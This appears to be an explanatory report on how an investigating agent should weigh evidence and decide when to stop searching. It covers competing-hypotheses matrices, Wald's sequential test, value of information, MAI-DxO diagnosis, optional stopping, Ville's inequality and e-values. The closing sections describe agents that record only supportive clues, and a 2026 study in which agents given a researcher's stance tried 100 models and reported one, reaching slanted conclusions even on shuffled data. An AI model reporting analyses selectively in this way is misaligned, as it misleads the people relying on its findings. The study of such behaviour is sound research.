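Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for comparing several explanations against the same evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it for people who settle on a likely answer early and then look for evidence to support it. His *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence (including assumptions and things that are missing), and puts both into a matrix. They then remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well and rank the explanations by trying to disprove each one. They check how much the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence, report how likely each explanation is, and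 say what future events would change the conclusion.

This matrix compares explanations for the depot fire. C means the evidence is consistent with the explanation, and I means it is inconsistent. Each number is the assumed probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true.

| Evidence | Drone | Missile debris | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black smoke over the tanks | C (0.90) | C (0.90) | C (0.90) |
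| Tracking records show no missile | C (0.80) | I (0.01) | C (0.80) |
| Depot logs show no leak | C (0.80) | C (0.80) | I (0.01) |
| Air defences reported no drone | I (0.40) | C (0.80) | C (0.80) |

The smoke fits all three explanations equally well, so it can't help to choose between them. Heuer warns that much of the evidence for a favoured explanation fits the other explanations equally well. In an example from *GroundWork* (2026), software retrieved evidence on two opposed forecasts about reliance on China for magnets, and much of it described conditions common to both.

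Heuer gives the most weight to evidence that is inconsistent with an explanation, because a single contradiction may be enough to reject it, while evidence that fits it may also fit others. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate hypotheses, describes the same ranking rule.

In the depot matrix, each explanation has one inconsistency, so counting inconsistencies produces a three-way tie. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, which assumes that the items are independent, favours a drone by 40 to 1 over either rival. Counting gives a silent air-defence system the same weight as records that almost rule out a missile. Heuer acknowledges that counting gives only a rough ranking and suggests probabilities as a refinement. Counting also leaves out how likely each explanation was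 at the start. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the method can depart from Bayes' rule when those starting probabilities are far from equal.

Controlled tests of Heuer's method have mostly found no improvement in judgment. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades. One group used Heuer's method, and the other worked as it liked. Participants had already estimated how reliable each kind of evidence was, so the researchers could calculate the answers those estimates implied.

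The method made no significant difference to how close people came to those answers. In both groups, people gave the two options probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and they moved too little from 50% in response to the evidence. Those who used the method were slightly less consistent between matching cases. They also gave weight to evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss, on average about a third as much as they gave to evidence they had rated as certain.

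An earlier experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts had more mixed results. Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' actual value, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But their probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the control group's, and they were less likely to use relevant information about how common each possibility was.

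The method's users also struggle with circular reporting. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

The bias Heuer wanted to correct may be less common among analysts than he thought. In a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, about two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each explanation without being taught the method, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

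These experiments gave participants the explanations in advance, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method helps people think of a missing one, such as a fire started by an insider. The matrix seems useful to an agent for listing explanations and looking for evidence that separates them. The agent should base its final probabilities on likelihood ratios, not on a count of inconsistencies.

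### What researchers have measured

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies, though they examined only 48 in full detail and set aside 14 as unrelated to open-source intelligence. More than 20 studies named hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) as a concern. Only one study measured how often it happened in the final output of an open-source intelligence system. That system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a private collection of documents, had a hallucination rate of 4%. Its citations were accurate 96% of the time, but an accurate citation can still lead to a false report or to a copy of a report the system has already counted.

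Verification was a main subject of six studies, compared with 14 for collecting information and 12 for analysing it. None proposed a complete verification process that compared sources, tracked where each item came from and looked for planted material. None saved snapshots of its online sources, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the tests. The studies of agents tested them only under benign conditions, and none examined whether human oversight worked.

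The reviewers selected the studies by expert judgment rather than a fully repeatable search, and most date from 2023 to 2025. The 4% rate is therefore weak evidence about current models, and even weaker evidence about agents that search the open web. One reviewed study classified 9% of 1.96 million tweets from open-source intelligence communities as misinformation. None of the studies measured how such errors combine with a model's own errors.

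## Calculating whether another search is worth its cost

Once an agent has a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and a standard of proof to meet, it can calculate when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for this, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, such as "the video shows the depot" and "the video shows another site", and works like this:

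1. Choose how often the test may confirm a false claim and how often it may deny a true one, say 5% and 10%.
2. Turn those error rates into two bounds:

$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-0.10}{0.05} = 18, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{0.10}{1-0.05} \approx 0.105.$$

3. Start with a ratio of 1 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence.
4. Confirm the claim if the ratio reaches 18, deny it if the ratio falls to 0.105, and otherwise get another item.

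*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures to explain the method. Any run of evidence that reaches the upper bound of 18 is at least 18 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. So if the test confirms 90% of true claims, it can confirm at most 5% of false ones (90% divided by 18). The same reasoning gives the lower bound.

Suppose each item points the right way 75% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. An item for the claim then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an item against it has a ratio of 1/3. Opposite items cancel out, so the combined ratio depends only on which side is ahead and by how many items. A lead of two for the claim gives a ratio of 9, which is short of 18, and a lead of three gives 27. A lead of two against the claim gives 1/9, or 0.111, which is just above the lower bound. The test therefore stops when either side is three items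 ahead.

A lead of three overshoots both bounds, so the real error rates are lower than the planned ones. The exact formulas in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, give 1/28, or 3.6%, for both. Each item moves the lead half a step towards the right answer on average (0.75 minus 0.25). The final lead is three the right way in 27 cases out of 28 and three the wrong way in the other, which averages 2.79. Dividing 2.79 by a half gives an average of 5.6 items.

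An agent that always took a majority vote of nine items would be wrong 4.9% of the time. To do as well as the test, it would need 11 items, which gives an error rate of 3.4%. The test needs about half as many on average because it stops early when the evidence is one-sided, and 44% of runs end after three items. About 6% of runs, however, need more than 11. Waiting for a lead of five cuts the error rate to 0.4% and takes only 9.9 items on average.

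### What the optimality theorem assumes

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer items on average, whether the claim is true or false. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect a test to save items in one case by using more in the other.

The theorem assumes two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible result. It also assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed, so that no item affects another and all have the same probabilities. An investigation of the depot video meets neither condition. "Another site" covers thousands of places, some of which look more like the depot than others, and a satellite image is a different kind of evidence from a weather report. The agent can still multiply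 likelihood ratios that differ from item to item if the items are independent, but the theorem no longer guarantees that its rule is the quickest.

The error rates are also accurate only if the ratios are, as with the overrated clues in the first section. If the items are worthless and point either way at random, one side will still get three ahead, after nine items on average. Wald's test has no outcome for evidence that can't settle the question, so the agent will then report 96% confidence in an answer picked at random.

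### The value of one more item

Wald's bounds depend on error rates but not on the cost of a search or the initial probability of the claim. The Bayesian approach includes both. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) considered someone who can stop and act at each stage or make another observation at a cost, and who incurs a loss for acting wrongly. They described the best policy under very general assumptions and gave explicit solutions for two actions with linear costs.

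How much evidence the agent needs depends heavily on the starting odds. With the newsroom's losses (9 for a false confirmation, 6 for a false denial and 0.5 for a referral), the agent needs odds of 17 to 1 to confirm and 1 to 11 to deny. If it starts from even odds, it again needs a lead of three either way. If it starts from odds of 1 to 9, it needs a lead of five to confirm, but a single contrary item is enough to deny.

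Those thresholds compare the answers the agent could give now. To decide whether to search first, it needs the value of information, which is the expected reduction in loss from seeing one more item before deciding. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the caption is true. Confirming has an expected loss of 0.9, so referral is better, at 0.5. One more item could have these results:

| Result | Chance | New probability | Best action | Expected loss |
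|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the caption | 70% | 96.4% | Confirm | 0.321 |
| Contradicts it | 30% | 75% | Refer | 0.5 |

The expected loss after the item is 0.7 × 0.321 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.375. The item cuts the expected loss by 0.125, so it is worth obtaining if doing so adds less than that to the loss.

The price of a search has to be in the same units as the losses. If a referral counts as a loss of 0.5 units and takes half an hour of an editor's time, which costs $30, then one unit is $60 and a 60-cent search has a price of 0.01 units. If the newsroom is waiting, the agent should add something for the delay. It should ignore what it has already spent because, as the MIT notes explain, that money is gone whatever the agent does, and the next search may still be worth its price.

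An item has no value if it can't change what the agent does. At 98.8%, a contrary item would only lower the agent's confidence to 96.4%, and it would still confirm the video. At 96.4%, another item is worth 0.107, because a contrary result would bring the agent back to 90% and make it refer the video instead. Crossing the 94.4% threshold therefore isn't enough reason to stop if searches take few resources.

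An overconfident agent will get this calculation wrong. If it assigns a probability of 98.8% when the evidence supports only 90%, it will calculate that the next item is worth nothing and confirm with an expected loss of 0.9.

### Looking only one step ahead

At 50%, the next item would move the agent to either 75% or 25%. It should refer the video in both cases, so checking the item is worth nothing. Checking two items is also worth nothing, because they can move the agent no further than 90% or 10%, where referral is still best.

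Three items can change the decision. There is a 44% chance that all three agree, which moves the agent's estimate to 96.4% or 3.6% and lets it confirm or deny. Checking three items cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to about 0.40. An agent that evaluates searches one at a time would miss this gain because it would stop before the first one.

The correct calculation looks at whole plans. Let $L(p)$ be the expected loss of the best action at probability $p$, and $c$ the price of an item. The lowest achievable expected cost is

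$$V(p) = \min\bigl\{L(p),\; c + qV(p^{+}) + (1-q)V(p^{-})\bigr\},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the next item supports the claim, and $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities after a supporting and a contrary item. The agent can solve this by working backwards. With no items left it must act, so its cost is $L(p)$. From that it can work out the cost with one item left, then with two, and so on up to its budget.

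This table gives the total expected cost, including searches and any wrong answers, of some simple plans that start at 50%. Referring at once costs 0.5.

| Stop at a lead of | Average items | Items at 0.01 | Items at 0.03 | Items at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.6 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Four | 7.8 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Five | 9.9 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The break-even cost is about 0.052 per item. At 0.01, the agent should keep investigating well past its threshold for confirming, while at 0.06 it should pass the video to a person immediately.

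If each search costs 0.1, the agent should refer the video without searching at 50%, but search for another item at 90%, where the item is worth 0.125. More searching is worthwhile when the agent is nearly sure because a few searches are likely to settle the case, which is unlikely at 50%.

Without the option to refer, the solution is simpler. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, explain that their proof of the optimality theorem depended on certain sets of starting probabilities being convex. With two hypotheses, this means that the agent should stop and confirm in one unbroken range of probabilities, stop and deny in another, and search in the single range between them.

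One-step calculations work better when a single search can be decisive. Suppose the only open question is whether the depot video is new, and the agent is considering the search for earlier copies from the previous section. If it starts at a 50% probability that the video is new, finding an older copy lowers that to about 1%, and the agent can deny the caption. Finding nothing raises it to 77%, and the agent should refer. The search cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.35, so it is worth running if it costs no more than about 0.15. An item that is right 75% of the time, however, is worth nothing from the same 50% starting point. This is a good reason to start with checks that can refute the claim.

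All these figures assume that the next item will be as informative as the last. Real searches tend to return copies of reports the agent has already seen, and an agent that expects ten new items when only three exist will overestimate the value of searching further.

### Which source to open first

When sources differ in cost and in what they may contain, the agent also has to choose the order in which to search them. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved one version of this problem, now often called the Pandora's box problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown value. The searcher keeps only the best prize found.

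Weitzman's rule gives each box a score, its reservation value. This is the value $z$ at which someone already holding a prize worth $z$ would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box:

$$\text{cost of opening} = E[\max(\text{prize} - z,\, 0)].$$

The searcher opens the boxes from highest score to lowest and stops when the best prize so far is worth at least as much as the highest score among the unopened boxes.

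Suppose the agent wants the best available copy of the depot video. It can write to the person who posted it, look in a news agency's archive, or download a compressed copy from a repost.

| Source | Cost | What it may yield | Expected gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who posted it | 1 | 10% chance of the original, worth 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Agency archive | 1 | 50% chance of a good copy, worth 10 | 4 | 8 |
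| Repost | 0.5 | Compressed copy, worth 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the rule, the agent starts with the person who posted the video, even though that source has the lowest expected gain. A long shot is worth trying first because success makes the other sources unnecessary, and the agent can still fall back on them if it fails. Following the rule gives an expected gain of 8.1, compared with 7.7 for opening the sources in order of expected gain and continuing as long as another is worth opening.

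The rule requires the boxes to be independent. Suppose the agency gets its copies from the people who post them, so finding the video in the archive shows that this person answers requests. The chance of getting the original is, say, 20% if the archive has the video and zero if it doesn't. Each source on its own has the same chances as before, but the best order changes. Starting with the archive now gives an expected gain of 8.25, compared with 7.85 for writing to the person first. No ranking fixed in advance can reflect this, because one source's score depends on what the agent found in another.

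The rule also assumes that the searcher can see every box at the start, but in an investigation one source often reveals the next. Imagine that the archive has no copy of the video but is the only place that lists the address of the person who posted it. The archive's score is negative, so an agent following the rule would never open it and would take the repost, gaining 5.5. If the agent instead opened the archive, wrote to the person and kept the repost as a fallback, it would gain 5.95.

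The bigger mismatch with the Pandora's box problem is that an investigator rarely keeps only the best item. Two moderate clues from separate sources can together settle a question that neither settles alone. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* makes a similar distinction. Its related work includes a 2026 study by Belloni and colleagues that treats choosing among several models' answers as a Pandora's box problem. In the paper's own model, evidence about a yes-or-no question accumulates from sources with different prices, delays and accuracies.

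In that model, the best policy may have to query every source, but a much simpler one comes close when the required confidence is high. It uses at most two sources, one that builds up evidence efficiently if the answer is yes and one that does so if it is no. The agent queries the first while the evidence favours yes and the second while it favours no. When each answer carries little information, the best plan that fixes all the queries in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential one.

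The model assumes that the accuracy of each source is known. This may be reasonable for a fraud filter that has processed a million transactions, but an agent investigating the depot fire has no such record for most of its sources.

### Choosing medical tests with MAI-DxO

Medical diagnosis is a useful setting for testing these ideas because medical tests have prices and the cases have known answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the results. If the published case doesn't include a test, this model invents a plausible finding, because answering "not available" had revealed which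 tests weren't part of the expected diagnostic process.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold. In one version, the panel also receives the estimated price of a test before ordering it and can cancel the order.

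| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians (56 most recent cases) | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three MAI-DxO versions in the table used o3, so comparing them with o3 alone shows how much the choice of tests matters. The budgeted version was slightly more accurate than o3 alone and cost less than a third as much. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues say that o3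 seemed to lack "a theory of information value", ordering tests that were reasonable given its current hypotheses instead of those that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar.

Going from the budgeted version to the combined panels raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost by $4,788 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. The extra spending is worthwhile only if a missed diagnosis does at least that much harm.

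MAI-DxO judges the value of a test through discussion among the five roles, not with an equation like the one above, and the model estimates the probabilities itself. All the simulated patients were ill, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy patient. The physicians couldn't look anything up.

*Science* published newer results in October 2026. 박 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians working unaided and 36% for those with textbooks and internet search. On cases from emergency admissions, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. The comparison didn't include the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hardest cases. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику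 лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added a further gain. Saving money is therefore at least as strong a reason to use a method like this as accuracy.

### Stopping when a model's answers agree

Several researchers have applied sequential tests to a different kind of evidence, a model's repeated answers. Developers often run a model 40 or 64 times on the same question and take the most common answer. This tends to improve accuracy, but most of the runs are wasted when the first few agree.

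Lee and colleagues use Wald's test to stop earlier. They test whether the two most common answers so far are equally likely or the leader has a 50.01% share of the two. They also accept a 95% type II error rate, which puts both bounds very close to 1. These settings work out to stopping when the leading answer is three samples ahead. This rule offers little protection against a false leader, because one of two equally likely answers will eventually get three ahead.

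On graduate-level science questions, o3-mini at its low reasoning setting still used 86% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with this method than with 40 samples. It scored 66.7%, compared with 68.2% for 40 samples. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its score rose from 70% with 40 samples to 80% with the method, possibly because the test can take more than 40 samples when the answers are split. On one such problem, a variant of the test took 63 samples and chose the correct answer, which only nine of them had given.

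Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, add a prior, learned from earlier questions, for how concentrated the model's answers usually are. Their method stops sampling when the leading answer is probably the one the model gives most often. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives one of them 75% of the time, requiring 95% confidence again means waiting for a lead of three. With more possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. They prove that when the shape of the distribution is known, counting the top two answers separately and grouping the rest is as efficient as the exact method in the limit of very high confidence.

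In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95% requirement, the method that uses prior information took about 12 samples, while a standard method without it took about 25. At a 70% requirement, the standard method stopped too early, after one sample, and found the most common answer only half the time.

These methods identify the answer the model gives most often, which can be wrong. On a set of common-sense questions, the standard method identified the most common answer 99.6% to 100% of the time for three models, but only 86% to 90% of those answers were correct. Extra samples barely improved accuracy. With the learned prior and a 95% requirement, Qwen-2.5-72B stopped after one sample and got 86.3% right, while the standard method took about five samples and got 87.2% right.

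Repeated samples can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Suppose an agent asks a model 20 times whether the video shows the depot, and every answer is yes. Treating each answer as an independent clue with a ratio of 3 would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. But if the model confuses this depot with a similar one in another country, all 20 answers will probably be yes anyway. The samples are drawn independently, but like 20 news sites that copied one post, they share a source, since each comes from the same model, with the same picture and the same gaps in its knowledge.

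Suppose that a model's most common answer to a yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time, whether the truth is yes or no. Even an unlimited number of samples would then give a likelihood ratio of only 9 in favor of that answer. The first few samples show the model's most common answer, and later ones add almost nothing.

Agreement between samples can still be informative. Lee and colleagues found that when no answer got more than half of the samples, the most common one was usually wrong, and Kalai and colleagues improved models' scores by having them abstain when two answers differed. An agent can therefore treat disagreement as a warning and agreement as one piece of evidence, weighted by a ratio measured on similar questions with known answers. For stronger evidence than that, it needs information the model hasn't already taken into account, such as a satellite image from 4 March.

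## Whether choosing when to stop distorts the result

The stopping rules in the previous section all let the agent look at its results before deciding whether to continue. An agent could abuse this by continuing to search while the evidence is against a drone and stopping as soon as it favours one. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and have argued since the 1940s about whether it distorts the result.

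Choosing when to stop can distort the result of an ordinary significance test. These tests calculate a p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as the observed ones if there is no real effect. Researchers usually report an effect when the p-value is below 5%. Suppose an agent uses old records to test whether depot fires are more common on nights with drone alerts, and in fact they aren't. If it tests once, at the end, it will wrongly report a link 5% of the time. If it tests after each tenth of the records and stops at the first p-value below 5%, it will wrongly report a link nearly 20% of the time. Klim McPherson calculated that figure for clinical trials in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a rate of 19% in 10,000 simulated trials.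 In an example from Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, testing after every observation raised the rate to 26.1%. An agent that could keep adding observations and testing without limit would be certain to get a false positive eventually.

McPherson's remedy was to require a stricter p-value, below 1.07%, at each of the ten tests, which brings the overall rate back to 5%. But this means fixing the number of tests in advance, which an agent can't easily do in an open-ended investigation. People often don't do it either. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

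### The likelihood principle

*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) illustrates the dispute with fruit flies. Someone catches 12 flies, 9 with white eyes and 3 with red, and wants to know whether the population is evenly split. If the plan was to catch 12 flies, the p-value is about 0.07. If the plan was to keep catching flies until 3 had red eyes, the p-value for the same flies is about 0.03, which counts as significant.

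Under both plans, these flies are 4.8 times as probable if 75% of the population has white eyes as if 50% does. The plan changes both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out in the likelihood ratio.

According to the likelihood principle, such ratios contain all the evidence the data provide about the hypotheses. The reason for stopping is then irrelevant unless it is itself evidence, as it would be if the agent stopped because the depot's owner had started deleting files. George Barnard was probably the first to draw this conclusion, in the late 1940s, according to *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018). Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that researchers don't need a plan for stopping and can quit when they get tired or run out of money.

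Berger and Wolpert (1988) defended the same view in their book *The likelihood principle*. They objected that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done if the results had been different, perhaps even on whether a grant would have come through. Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, calls that a caricature. In her view, a p-value of 0.02 from a planned sample of 100 is still valid, whatever the researcher might have been tempted to do if the results had been different. But if the researcher kept trying until something worked, readers need to know how often that procedure finds an effect when none exists. Mayo argues that a likelihood ratio measures only how well the hypotheses fit the data, not how reliable the method was.

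### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

The statistician Peter Armitage raised the objection with Savage at a 1959 meeting, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios don't depend on the stopping rule, but he thought this was a flaw in them. If someone deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether a Bayesian who sampled for long enough could be sure of making a true hypothesis look improbable.

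Savage answered with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Suppose someone wants to prove that it is mostly red, and draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, like the depot clues in the previous section. Red draws therefore have to outnumber black draws by three, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of this happening is only 1/27, or 3.7%, however long they keep drawing.

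Armitage considered a harder case, in which the unknown quantity could have any value. If the analyst treats all values on an unlimited scale as equally likely, Armitage is right, and sampling for long enough will always make the true value look improbable. Savage's guarantee requires a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, and it holds only on average over that prior. Savage conceded that if the true value is very slightly below zero, someone who keeps sampling for long enough is almost sure to persuade the analyst that it is above zero.

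Fletcher argues that a stopping rule can be troubling without making error certain. Suppose half the flies in a population have white eyes, and a researcher samples them until the evidence favours a figure of 60% over 50%, or stops after seven flies if it never does. The researcher will end up with evidence for the wrong figure 73% of the time. But the likelihood ratio at that point is never more than 1.2, so anyone who reads it correctly will hardly change their mind. Choosing when to stop can easily produce misleading evidence, but that evidence is rarely strong.

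Barnard had also qualified the principle by 1959. He now thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among specified hypotheses, but relevant when testing a single hypothesis with no specified alternative. The depot fire falls between these two cases because its possible causes include "none of these", which gives no definite probability for any piece of evidence.

### Ville's inequality

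A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 narrows the dispute. If a claim is false, the chance that a correctly computed likelihood ratio ever reaches $k$ in its favour is at most $1/k$:

$$P(\text{ratio ever reaches } k \mid \text{claim false}) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The depot clues show why. If the claim is false, the next clue triples the ratio 25% of the time and divides it by 3 the other 75%. On average, the clue multiplies the ratio by 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1, so no stopping rule can push the average above its starting value of 1. If more than 5% of false claims reached a ratio of 20, those cases alone would bring the average above 1, because 0.05 × 20 = 1 and a ratio can't be negative.

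So an agent that waits for a ratio of 20 will confirm at most 5% of false claims, even if it checks after every search and never gives up. With these clues the figure is 3.7%, because the ratio jumps from 9 to 27. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, identify this overshoot as the reason the bound isn't always exact. Stopping after at most nine clues lowers the figure to 3.2%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how someone who commits to such a limit can use a threshold below $k$, though they may lose the guarantee if they continue past the limit.

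The bound applies to the highest ratio the agent ever reaches. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, explains that 1 divided by this peak can serve as a p-value. An agent whose ratio reached 20 and then fell to 5 could report a p-value of 0.05, but it should calculate its confidence from the current ratio of 5.

Fewer than 95% of confirmed claims may be true even when the bound holds. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 captions, of which 100 are true. Up to 45 of the 900 false captions may reach a ratio of 20 and be confirmed. If 45 do, along with 90 of the true ones, a third of the confirmed captions are false. An agent that uses Bayes' rule accounts for the low share of true captions by starting from odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 20 raises its confidence in a caption to only 69%.

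As with Wald's test, the guarantee depends on the likelihood ratios being right. If each clue's true ratio is 1.5 but the agent counts it as 3, the chance of confirming a false claim rises from 3.7% to 30%. If the clues are worthless, an agent that waits long enough is certain to confirm the false claim. So asking how often the procedure goes wrong, as Mayo does, is a good way to test an agent that estimates its own ratios, even for someone who accepts the likelihood principle.

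Bayesians can have a practical reason to care about stopping rules too. If a propagandist knows that a newsroom confirms a caption once it is 94.4% confident, they can keep supplying material until the newsroom reaches that threshold, then stop. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) argues that stopping rules matter when a decision-maker's policy can influence someone else's choice of rule, and that Bayesians and frequentists agree more than people usually think.

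### E-values

Ville's inequality also applies to statistics other than likelihood ratios. An e-value is any non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no real effect. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet. A gambler pays $1 for a ticket that returns $1 or less on average if there is no effect, then stakes all the winnings on the next result. Turning $1 into $20 is strong evidence of a real effect.

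E-values allow anytime-valid inference, in which a test's error rates hold no matter when the investigator chooses to stop. In return, these tests may be less able to detect real effects. A common formula converts a p-value $p$ into an e-value of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of about 2.2. An e-value of 20 in a single test requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used this idea to build a system called POPPER. One language-model agent designs a test of something that should be observable if a hypothesis is true. The agent sees the names of the available data tables and columns, but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on its result. Another model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes the code to run it. POPPER converts each p-value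 into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which limits the false positive rate to 10%. Otherwise, it continues testing, up to a limit of three or five tests.

For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune protein, the first test found nothing and halved the total to 0.5. Another test had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. One test produced no p-value, and the last, with a p-value of 0.00047, raised the total to about 31. The figures imply that the test without a p-value also halved the total, so looking in the wrong place weakened the case for the hypothesis.

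To measure the false positive rate, the researchers shuffled the columns of their data, which destroyed any real relationships. They used questions from six fields (DiscoveryBench) and questions about two immune proteins. The target rate was 10%.

| Version | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| P-values pooled by Fisher's older method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
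| Model estimates the likelihood ratios | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |
| No relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

POPPER stayed close to the target and accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. The same procedure failed badly with a weaker model, because the guarantee assumes that each test is relevant and each p-value is valid. Without the relevance check, an agent may find a real effect that has no bearing on the hypothesis. Shuffled data are also an easy case because they contain no relationships. Real data contain many correlations that have other causes, and a valid p-value doesn't show which cause is responsible.

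Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) later found a similar weakness in *E-valuator*, when they used likelihood ratios to detect when an agent's run was going to fail. They had to estimate those ratios, and a threshold based on Ville's inequality then raised too many false alarms on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. Setting the threshold from a few hundred earlier runs with known outcomes fixed this. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) doesn't need such runs and keeps separate totals for answering and abstaining, but its guarantee covers drift in a signal from the model's reasoning, not whether the answer is right. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) extends the approach from one hypothesis to many by limiting the expected share of reported findings that are false.

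### Choosing what to record

The results so far assume that the agent counts all its evidence. Leaving some out is a different problem, and neither school's methods can correct for it. Suppose the claim is false and the agent examines ten of the usual clues. If it counts them all, it has a 3.2% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20. If it records only the clues that support the claim, it needs just three of them, and the chance rises to 47%. *Optional stopping does not bias parameter estimates (if done correctly)* makes the same distinction with simulated studies. In its simulations, reporting only the studies that came out as hoped biases the results even when every study had a fixed size.

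Inventing the hypothesis after seeing the evidence has a similar effect. If an agent runs independent tests of 20 false explanations, and each has a 5% chance of reaching a ratio of 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Bayes' rule corrects for this if the agent gave each explanation a share of the starting probability before seeing the evidence, but it can't have given a share to an explanation it made up later to fit that evidence.

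Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some prompts described a researcher who supported immigration and others described one who opposed it, but all asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The two groups of agents tended to reach opposite conclusions, even on shuffled data that contained no real effect.

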